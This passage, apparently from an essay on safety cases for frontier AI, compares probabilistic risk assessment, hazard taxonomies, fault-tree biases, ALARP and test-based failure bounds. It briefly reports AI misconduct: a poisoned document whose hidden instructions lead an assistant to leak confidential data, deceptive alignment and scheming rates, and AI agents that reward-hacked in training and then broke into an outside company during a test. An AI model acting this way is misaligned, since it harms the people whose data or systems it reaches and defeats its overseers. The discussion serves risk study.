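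The commenter who questioned Krys about SaferAI's stepwise models made a broader version of the same argument. He thought a risk model should be judged first on whether it captures every consideration that could massively change the final figure, and only then on whether it has good data on single steps. Besides the way attackers and defenders respond to profits and losses, he listed several considerations that SaferAI's formula for cybercrime leaves out, and he suspected there were others. Attackers run out of easy targets, and companies or governments may intervene drastically once losses look likely to become very large. AI may make new kinds of attack possible. It may also help defenders find flaws in their own software, although finding many at once could backfire if companies are slow to install the fixes.

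Only one item on this list, new kinds of attack, is a missing hazard. The others change the size of hazards that the model already includes, and several would make them smaller. A model can therefore list every hazard and still be badly wrong in either direction. If an estimate is too high because it ignores better defences, adding a remainder would not correct it.

His remedy, asking experts for the total, works only if they think of the important considerations. The psychology studies described below suggest that people often don't notice what a list of causes leaves out.

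### A framework that puts breadth first

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment offer a complete procedure for a broad assessment. They adapt the engineering practice of listing accident scenarios and estimating the probability and consequences of each. They accept that analysts can rarely achieve both depth and breadth, and they choose breadth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" often matters more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The procedure comes as a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing at publication.

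Assessors begin by recording which system they are assessing, the period their estimates cover (such as one year or five) and their assumptions, for example that the system has no direct access to the internet. They also choose a level of detail, from the quickest version, which covers broad groups of features, to the most thorough, which covers single features and how they interact.

They then work through a taxonomy with four main categories. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about dangerous subjects such as biology. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the parts of society and nature that could suffer harm. Each category divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim the lowest levels are complete, and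 they expect assessors to add to them.

To find hazards, assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both competence, where the system succeeds at something harmful, and incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Ordinary tests are better at finding incompetence, because testers can specify correct answers in advance more easily than they can specify every harmful thing a system might do well.

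For each hazard, assessors write out a pathway from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it later while handling a routine query, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can find such a pathway by working forwards from the assistant's ability to take in documents or backwards from the leak.

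They next give the outcome a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with corresponding descriptions for financial losses, environmental damage and other harms. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. To choose one, assessors break the scenario into steps, as in this simple case:

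P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Many kinds of evidence can inform the estimate for a step. For example, if red-teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can consider how closely the test resembled real conditions and then use that rate as partial evidence for the chance that a criminal would get past it.

Finally, the spreadsheet looks up each combination of severity and likelihood in a table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates, and then use the highest remaining estimate.

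### Whether the bands and the total hold up

Wide bands suit the available evidence. An assessor who can't defend "1 in 3,000" may well be able to defend "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000". A colleague who thinks the chance is 1 in 50 can still see at once that they disagree. Some published bands need correcting, though.

The likelihood levels are continuous down to 1 in 100 million, but the next and lowest level starts at 1 in a trillion, so a 1-in-a-billion scenario has no level. If an assessor rounds it down to the lowest level, the risk level for an event that kills more than 500 million people drops from 6 to 0.

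Some of the everyday examples meant to help assessors choose a level are misplaced. Rolling three double sixes in a row has a chance of 1 in 46,656 but is listed in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A straight flush in poker (about 1 in 70,000) is in a more likely band than four of a kind (about 1 in 4,000), so the two seem to have been swapped. These mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the dice example would be wrong by a factor of at least 46.

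Using bands for every step of a pathway causes a more serious problem. If the likelihoods of three steps could each lie anywhere within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere within a factor of a thousand. That range covers three likelihood levels, and the assessor must pick one.

The final risk levels also hide differences that a safety case would need to show. An event that kills more than 500 million people has risk level 8 whether its chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 200, and level 9 whether its chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 2. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters little for catastrophes this large, because even a very small probability implies substantial expected harm. That is a good reason to investigate the hazard, but it doesn't justify a vague answer in a safety case, which has to compare the risk with a limit.

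The overall figure has a different weakness, because it is a maximum and the argument for coverage depends on adding risks together. Suppose assessors find thirty distinct scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of killing between 700 and 40,000 people. Each has risk level 4, so the report card shows 4. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 1.5%, and a single scenario with that chance and severity would have level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues take the maximum so that minor scenarios don't dilute the worst one, as they would in an average, but a sum would also avoid this. They also describe the overall result as an estimate of "total quantified risk", which a maximum cannot provide.

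Adding up the entries as they stand would overstate the total risk, because the taxonomy's categories overlap on purpose. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, might appear under reasoning ability, knowledge of computer security, internet access and damage to infrastructure, and so be counted four times. Assessors would first have to merge entries that end in the same event. They could then use the spreadsheet's grid, which shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood. Ten distinct scenarios in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 have a combined chance of roughly 0.1% to 1%. A safety case could use that range, with a warning that keeping each team's highest estimate probably pushes it upwards.

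Even this corrected total would cover only the hazards assessors had found. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks and accept that no current method deals with them completely. But the report card they describe has no line for the buffer, so readers would have to decide its size themselves.

### What lists leave out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people judge a list with missing entries. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure in this study was a car that wouldn't start, and the main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 such cars and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of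 the main branches removed.

Suppose, for example, that the first group puts 40 cars under those three branches and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 under "all other problems", because the 40 cars now belong there too. *Fault Trees* mainly found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing and judged the visible branches as though they covered nearly every problem.

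In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still gave too little weight to the "all other" category. A further experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attributed this bias mainly to availability, the tendency to judge causes as likely when they come to mind easily. Unclear boundaries between categories also increased the bias.

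These experiments show the direction of the error better than its size. Mechanics have seen cars fail for all the reasons missing from the list, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so AI assessors may underestimate unlisted causes even more. But the mechanics were dividing a fixed number of failures. An AI assessor also has to estimate the total, and may overestimate it while giving too small a share to unlisted causes. At the least, if a developer shows experts its list of hazards and asks them for the chance of "anything else", it shouldn't treat the answer as unbiased.

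The same experiments found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. An AI taxonomy that divides cyberattacks into twenty entries and loss of control into three may therefore make cyberattacks look more likely, even if every entry is sensible. Broad coverage doesn't by itself prevent this, so assessors would do well to check the total for each hazard after finishing the entries.

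Companies can also leave out hazards deliberately. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human preprint that its author rewrote from an AI-generated draft, describes one example. OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion because it didn't fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. In May 2026 OpenAI included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The preprint found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between.

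OpenAI may have been right that persuasion was unlikely to kill thousands of people, but a reader who added up the risks in its 2025 framework would still have had no figure for the risk from persuasion. The author also argues that companies tend to drop risks that are hard to measure. If so, the hazards that remain on their lists will tend to be those that are easier to model in detail, and a precise total for them could look more complete than it is.

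An accident could in principle show whether a published list of hazards was complete, but only if someone had decided beforehand how specific an entry must be. Suppose that several AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, worked together to break into an outside company. Wisakanto and colleagues name harmful coordination between AI systems as a type of failure, and warn that safety measures that work in testing may fail in use. These entries don't describe agents attacking an outside company during a test, and they come without a probability, but someone could still say that they covered the break-in. If categories are broad enough, every accident will seem to have been on the list.

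### Sizing the remainder

A short calculation shows how much evidence a clean safety record provides about Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If unlisted catastrophes happen at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

P(none in T years) = e^(−rT)

Suppose a fleet of reactors has run for 10,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of that record would be about 0.005%, so we could nearly rule that rate out. Suppose frontier AI has gone four years without a catastrophe. The chance of that record is 99.6% if the rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and still 67% if the rate is 1 in 10. Four years without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over one a hundred times higher, even on the generous assumption that the rate stays the same as the models change.

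The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses events that have happened to estimate how often new kinds will appear. If *N* is the number of observed events and *N*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, then

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

If a database contains 200 AI incidents and 12 of them are the only examples of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate treats each of the 200 as equally likely to have been the last to arrive. The last one would have been new only if no other incident was of the same type, which is true of 12 in 200.

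The formula gives no answer for catastrophes, because none are on record and both numbers are therefore zero. Applied to smaller incidents, it gives the share of incidents that will be new, which is a poor guide to their share of the harm, since the 6% could cause most of it. It also assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, but a more capable model may cause incidents that earlier models couldn't. Finally, the result depends on how finely the incidents are classified. Dividing the same incidents into narrower types, so that 40 of them are the only examples of their type, would raise the estimate to 20%.

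A developer could apply the same formula to its experts' lists with little effort. Suppose twenty experts, working separately, each name five ways that a system could cause a catastrophe, and 18 of the 100 answers describe something nobody else mentioned. The formula gives an estimated 18% chance that one more answer from a similar expert would be new. This estimate doesn't measure the risk from unlisted hazards, and the list will look more complete than it is if the experts have read the same papers. But 18% is a clear sign that the search for hazards should continue.

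*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a more elaborate process for identifying unlisted hazards. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process repeats, which moves more events out of the unimagined group.

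Their starting model comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of events by that time and each *Z* is the loss from one event. Expected losses per year are then the average number of events per year times the average loss. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 and an average loss of $500 billion, they come to $500 million a year. An analyst who has never imagined a certain type of event will leave it out of both factors. If the missing type is rare but very costly, the estimated rate may be almost right while the average loss is far too low.

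Separating the two teams is sensible, because people who have spent weeks writing a scenario may come to find it more plausible than it is. Carpenter and colleagues also think that working through the details can reduce excessive fear, because a detailed scenario gives underwriters specific reasons to call an event unlikely. In their model, the process does better than an estimate from observed events alone, under what they call reasonable assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios. This is a low standard for AI, because an estimate based only on observed catastrophes would be zero.

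Their precedent is an American programme for terrorism insurance, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. For 2024, the government described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11:00 on a Tuesday, and specified the wind. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs. The exercise shows that companies can estimate the losses from an imaginary disaster if the description is detailed enough. However, the government did not ask how likely the attack was, which is the harder question for AI.

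The process reduces the remainder but doesn't directly measure it. The risk added in each round can help estimate how much is left. Suppose the first round of scenarios adds 45 in 100,000 to the estimated yearly risk, the second adds 15 and the third adds 5. If each later round added a third as much as the one before, the later rounds would add 2.5 in total. A developer could use that as a lower estimate of the remainder. It should not be the only estimate, because the additions can shrink when the team runs out of ideas, even if many hazards remain.

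### Objections to including a remainder

Any such figure is largely arbitrary, but leaving it out is arbitrary too, because that sets it at zero, a value almost nobody would defend. A more worrying problem is that the remainder can decide the outcome. If the limit is 1 in 10 million and every new system carries a remainder of 1 in 1,000, no developer can show that its system is safe enough, whatever evidence it collects. If developers choose their own remainder, they can choose one that gives the answer they want. For example, a company with a modelled risk of 40 and a limit of 50 could choose a remainder of 9 to keep the total under the limit.

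Someone other than the developer should therefore set the remainder, preferably before seeing the modelled total, and use the same rule for similar systems. The figure would still be a judgement, but it would be harder to adjust to get a convenient result. If the remainder alone determines whether the system passes, that should be stated in the safety case.

It is also hard to audit a figure for hazards that nobody has described. An auditor can check a claim that attackers fail at a certain step, but has nothing comparable to check here. She can still examine how the developer searched: how many people made lists, whether they worked separately, and how many hazards only one of them found. Over time she can also compare the list with events. If a share *s* of the risk comes from unlisted hazards, then

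total risk = listed risk / (1 − s)

Suppose a developer publishes a list of hazards, under a rule that fixes how specific each entry must be, and 6 of the next 20 serious incidents are not on it. Setting *s* at 30% would raise a listed risk of 40 to a total of 57, above the limit of 50. This assumes that lists miss catastrophes about as often as they miss smaller incidents. That may be false, but auditors can see the assumption and argue about it. The 30% is also very approximate, because it is based on only 20 incidents.

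The last objection is that nobody can tell from a remainder what to fix. Engineers can't build a filter against a hazard that nobody has named, and a breakdown by step, like SaferAI's, is much more useful for choosing between specific safeguards. But precautions such as releasing a system to a small group first, keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly and watching for unusual behaviour do work against unnamed hazards. A large remainder is a reason to spend more on these precautions. It is also why the safety team in this section's first example should stop refining its estimate of the modelled hazard and look for others. If the team finds one, it can estimate that hazard separately, reduce the remainder accordingly and start work on a specific safeguard.

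## The case against putting probabilities on AI catastrophe

Detailed risk models, and rough estimates of the risks they leave out, are useful only if there is reason to believe their probabilities. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has given such a reason for any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a new preface to the essay's 2026 reissue, they judge current estimates to be no more rigorous than those of 2024.

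They object that policymakers may treat a figure such as "10% over a few decades" like an insurer's estimate, although no validated model or method produced it. They don't accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead anyone, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the preface says that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good.

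### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The most common is to point to similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. It has to decide which drivers count as similar, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Similar cases are harder to find for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

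People have proposed comparing extinction caused by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity because the system is purely physical and they understand how it works. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies build and use AI.

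That leaves personal judgement. Others might trust a forecaster with a good record, but a record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by about 0.0001. On an ordinary question about something that does happen, a forecaster who said 71% beats one who said 70% by 0.0059. The second difference is about 59 times as large, although those forecasts were only one percentage point apart and the disaster forecasts differed by a factor of a hundred.

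A probability of extinction can still be meaningful, because Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability as a degree of confidence covers events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that definition, but they dispute that other people should act on one person's confidence. A government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited, and has to give them reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor set private decisions aside, and say that forecasts may help companies.

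A safety case is hard to place on either side of that line. The developer writes it, but if a regulator allows a release because of a figure in it, the figure becomes a basis for public policy. The argument then applies to reassuring figures as well as alarming ones. Anyone who rejects a 10% estimate of extinction risk for lack of a reference class should also reject a developer's claim that the risk is below one in ten million. Members of the public who bear the risk are as entitled to demand reasons as companies that bear the cost of regulation.

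### Pathways in place of a headline figure

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones recommend examining how a catastrophe could happen and what assumptions lie behind any figure. They also want the debate to focus on catastrophes in general, because a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

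The essay illustrates the problem with a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to rule out ways that AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though they could kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. It did not rule out an AI that secretly produces huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably questions why an AI that could commandeer so much industry unnoticed could not make more warheads too. This inconsistency can be spotted only because RAND described the pathways instead of just giving a probability for each.

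Their account of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company's systems, identifies several conditions that a developer could remedy without estimating the chance of another break-in. Undetected cheating had earned rewards during training. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

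But explaining one incident afterwards is easier than choosing among a hundred possible ones beforehand. A safety team with a long list of pathways and a limited budget has to decide which matter most, which requires some view of how likely each one is. The essay takes such a view when it calls some scenarios plausible and others far-fetched. SaferAI also starts from pathways, so the two sides disagree only about whether to put numbers on the steps.

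### The safety engineers' version

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, want a safety case to document how a developer has managed risk throughout a system's life. Engineers define the system and its setting, list the hazards, remove those they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. They record the remaining, or residual, risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

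Their worked example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events: the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training but has different ones. For both, a diagram connects the goal to controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control to evidence.

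A model learns about dangerous materials, including those used in weapons, from its training data, which is too large for developers to filter out all such information. Developers can use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, they can add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, though some harmful answers may still get through. Training on human feedback may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, which the risk owner may decide to accept.

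An engineer can act on this reasoning and a reviewer can challenge each step, but neither can tell from it when the developer has done enough. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. The right decision depends on how often people use the model and what happens when it schemes. If the test rates carried over to real use, which they may not, a model that schemed in 10% of one million tasks would do so 100,000 times, while an improved model that schemed in 1% of 20 million tasks would do so 200,000 times.

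A diagram without numbers can leave out hazards as easily as a calculation can. Feakins and colleagues say their two events are only two of many, so a real case would need to deal with the others before it could support the goal at the top.

Feakins and colleagues are also aware that a qualitative safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start of development. That is a good standard, but a developer that wants a favourable conclusion can word a qualitative case selectively, just as it can select the numbers in a quantitative one.

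### Numbers for confidence in an argument

Some engineers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. For NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for a case in which each technique gave an implausible result, and found one for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no published worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

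One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards and the claim that its engineers have eliminated or sufficiently controlled them all. The technique gives each piece of evidence three scores that add up to 1, for sufficiency (*S*), insufficiency (*I*) and uncertainty (*U*). A mathematical proof that a hazard is gone gets 0.8 for sufficiency, and there is one such proof for each of the first 20 hazards. Two pieces of evidence support the claim about the last hazard: an analysis of possible failures (*S* = 0.7, *I* = 0.1, *U* = 0.2) and test results (*S* = 0.5, *I* = 0.2, *U* = 0.3). The technique combines them as follows:

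S = (S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂) / (1 − S₁I₂ − I₁S₂) = 0.66 / 0.81 = 0.815

It then averages the sufficiency scores for all 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway compared the result with two versions in which something has gone badly wrong. In one, the proof for hazard 20 is worthless because somebody entered the wrong premises into the software that checks it. In the other, operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety limit allows.

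| Version | Hazards 1 to 19 | Hazard 20 | Hazard 21 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence holds | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.801 |
| Proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.80 each | 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.765 |
| Hazard 21 keeps occurring | 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.326 | 0.777 |

The technique's inventors treat an argument as acceptable when its sufficiency is much higher than its uncertainty. The uncertainty is just under 0.1 in all three versions, so all three pass. But the claim was that engineers had dealt with every hazard, so missing even one would make it false. If the scores were probabilities, the claim in the second version could be at most 5% likely, because a set of statements can't be more likely to all be true than the least likely statement in it.

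Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them has the opposite problem. Twenty independent claims, each 80% likely, have only about a 1% chance of all being true, so almost any large system would look unsafe. Claims in a safety case are seldom independent, and without knowing how they are related, an assessor can say only that the chance of all twenty being true is between 0 and 80%. If each claim is 99% likely, the range narrows to between 80% and 99%. These calculations therefore become informative when every claim is close to certain, which is rarely true of claims about frontier AI.

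Another counterexample concerns coverage. One technique gave 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 99.9% sure that their list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway changed the 99.9% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. A developer using this technique could report high confidence even while admitting that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend numerical confidence estimates against these criticisms. In their method, reviewers first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if it passes. The worthless proof would fail this review, so no one would go on to take an average. The calculation also multiplies by confidence in the conditions a step depends on, such as the list of hazards being complete.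 In the completeness example, where confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards is 90%, the result would drop from 89.9% to 0.09%.

This answers the counterexamples, but only by limiting what the number is used for. Reviewers first decide whether to accept each claim, then use the calculation to help see which accepted claims are weakest and where more evidence would be worth gathering. They still need to decide how confident they must be before they call a claim true. A claim at 5% confidence obviously fails, but under this method it isn't obvious whether one at 70% passes.

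Graydon and Holloway object more generally that nobody has shown that the techniques produce trustworthy results. They found only two empirical assessments among the twelve. In one, 31 students judged short arguments, and their answers differed from the technique's about as much as from their own earlier answers. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Neither study compared the results with what happened to real systems. Bloomfield and Rushby don't report such a comparison for their own method, and they acknowledge that few practitioners in the surveys they know of were enthusiastic about numbers.

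A developer should therefore not present "we are 95% confident in this safety case" as a measurement. This conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to estimates of harm, because Graydon and Holloway studied confidence in arguments, whereas a forecast of next year's ransomware losses is about countable events.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The sceptics still need a rule for deciding when a system is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British safety regulation principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The risk owner may stop adding safeguards when the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

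The principle seems to avoid any estimate of total risk, and to some extent it does, because it looks at one safeguard at a time. But the word "disproportionate" compares two quantities. Written as a calculation, the rule is that a developer must adopt a safeguard unless

cost > g × Δp × N × v

Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of an accident, *N* is the number of deaths it would cause, *v* is the value placed on preventing one death, and *g* is the multiple of the benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people, *v* is $10 million and *g* is 10. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000 prevents one expected death a year, worth $10 million. The cost is twice the benefit, so the developer must pay. If the safeguard lowers the probability by only 1 in 100,000, the cost is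 20 times the benefit and the developer may refuse. Two people who disagree by this factor of ten will reach opposite decisions, whether or not they write the figures down.

Applying the rule takes much less information when a safeguard is cheap. The developer must adopt a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 10 million, and people who disagree about almost everything else may agree that it does. Engineers can also often follow an industry's established standards without calculating anything. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI doesn't yet have such standards, so for expensive safeguards a developer would rely on its own unstated estimates.

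Feakins and colleagues use ALARP partly to deal with extinction. They observe that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate any risk assessment. But in the calculation above, an infinite loss would make every safeguard worth its cost, and the developer could never stop adding them. ALARP helps only if people give extinction a finite value or agree to decide without the calculation.

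ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") also can't show that a system should be released. It is a good way to choose safeguards, but it leaves out the most important number for a release decision, which is the risk that remains. A developer might adopt every practicable safeguard and still have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing millions of people. To rule that out, somebody has to set a limit on the remaining risk and judge whether the system is below it.

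### What a decision implies

Defenders of risk estimates sometimes reply that anyone who releases a system has already judged its risk acceptable, so the only choice is whether to state the judgement. For example, if a company expects $2 billion in benefits from a release, values the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, and goes ahead after weighing the two, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%.

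The reply is correct but limited, and it applies to sceptics too. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions, which is sensible only because an invasion seems very unlikely. But a decision implies at most a limit that the probability would have to meet for the decision to make sense. The same decision implies the same 0.2% whether the company has studied catastrophe for years or never thought about it. Regulators can fairly ask a company to state what its decision assumes, as long as nobody treats the answer as evidence that the assumption is true.

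A second reply, which SaferAI also makes, is that a rough number is easier to dispute than an adjective. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about how a seal would perform in the cold.

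Numbers do show that two people disagree, but to find out who is right, they need to know where the numbers came from. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. The claim is clear, but everyone would ask for the evidence, and without any, "80%" is no easier to correct than "probably". A bare probability of extinction has the same problem, which SaferAI avoids in its ransomware model by publishing the steps. The reply therefore supports publishing a number with its derivation, but gives little support to publishing the number alone.

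### Claims narrower than extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor say the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Their objections can therefore be strong for one AI risk and weak for another, as their three tests show when applied to different claims.

| Claim | Similar past cases | Tested theory | Can anyone check the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from ransomware next year | Many | For some steps of an attack | Yes, within about a year |
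| A biological attack with AI help that kills 1,000 people next year | Very few, and all without such help | For some steps of an attack | For some steps, but hardly for the total |
| Human extinction caused by AI this century | None | None | No |

Better data could answer the objections to estimating ransomware risk. Past attacks provide a baseline, and although nobody can be sure how much a new model will change it, forecasters can learn from their mistakes each year. A sceptic could accept such an estimate without contradicting anything in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. But none of the replies above removes their objections to estimating the risk of extinction.

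The risk of biological attacks is harder to estimate than the risk of ransomware, and it matters more to most safety cases. A developer can measure whether a model helps people with particular laboratory tasks, so part of the estimate can rest on experiments. It has much less evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or how likely they would be to succeed at every step. WASH-1400 estimated the risk of reactor accidents, which depends partly on valves and pumps that engineers could test, and reviewers still found its error ranges too narrow. AI developers can test less of what their estimates depend on, so their error ranges are likely to be even less reliable.

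A developer that estimated only the narrow risks would still have a coverage problem, because a claim about all catastrophes includes those in the third row of the table. The developer could limit the claim to the hazards for which it has evidence and state separately what it assumes about the rest. A regulator would then have to decide whether to accept that assumption, and could not use the ransomware figures to justify accepting it.

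## How small and how exact a probability the evidence can support

The narrowest claim a developer can make is about how often its system fails at one kind of task, and it can test that claim directly. Suppose it wants to show that an AI assistant rarely obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It tries *n* such documents, and the assistant never obeys. If the true chance of failure is *p*, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, a clean record has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

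(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 documents, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the assistant fails once during the trials, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

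If users give the assistant a billion tasks a year, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks allows 100,000 failures a year. To show that the expected number is below one a year, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure, which is as many tasks as users set in three years.

Most failures do little harm, so the developer also has to judge how often a failure leads to catastrophe. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit on catastrophes is one in ten million per year. With 100,000 failures a year, the system meets that limit only if fewer than one failure in a trillion ends in catastrophe. No test of the assistant can measure that chance. If the developer skipped this judgment and tested directly for catastrophes, it would need 3 × 10¹⁶ trials without a catastrophe, which would cost $300 trillion at a cent each.

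### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an analyst who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

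P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A failure-free year therefore gives only even odds of a second one, and 99% confidence that the next year will be failure-free requires 99 failure-free years. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and the record of earlier products, and thought it useful but far too weak to close a gap of this size.

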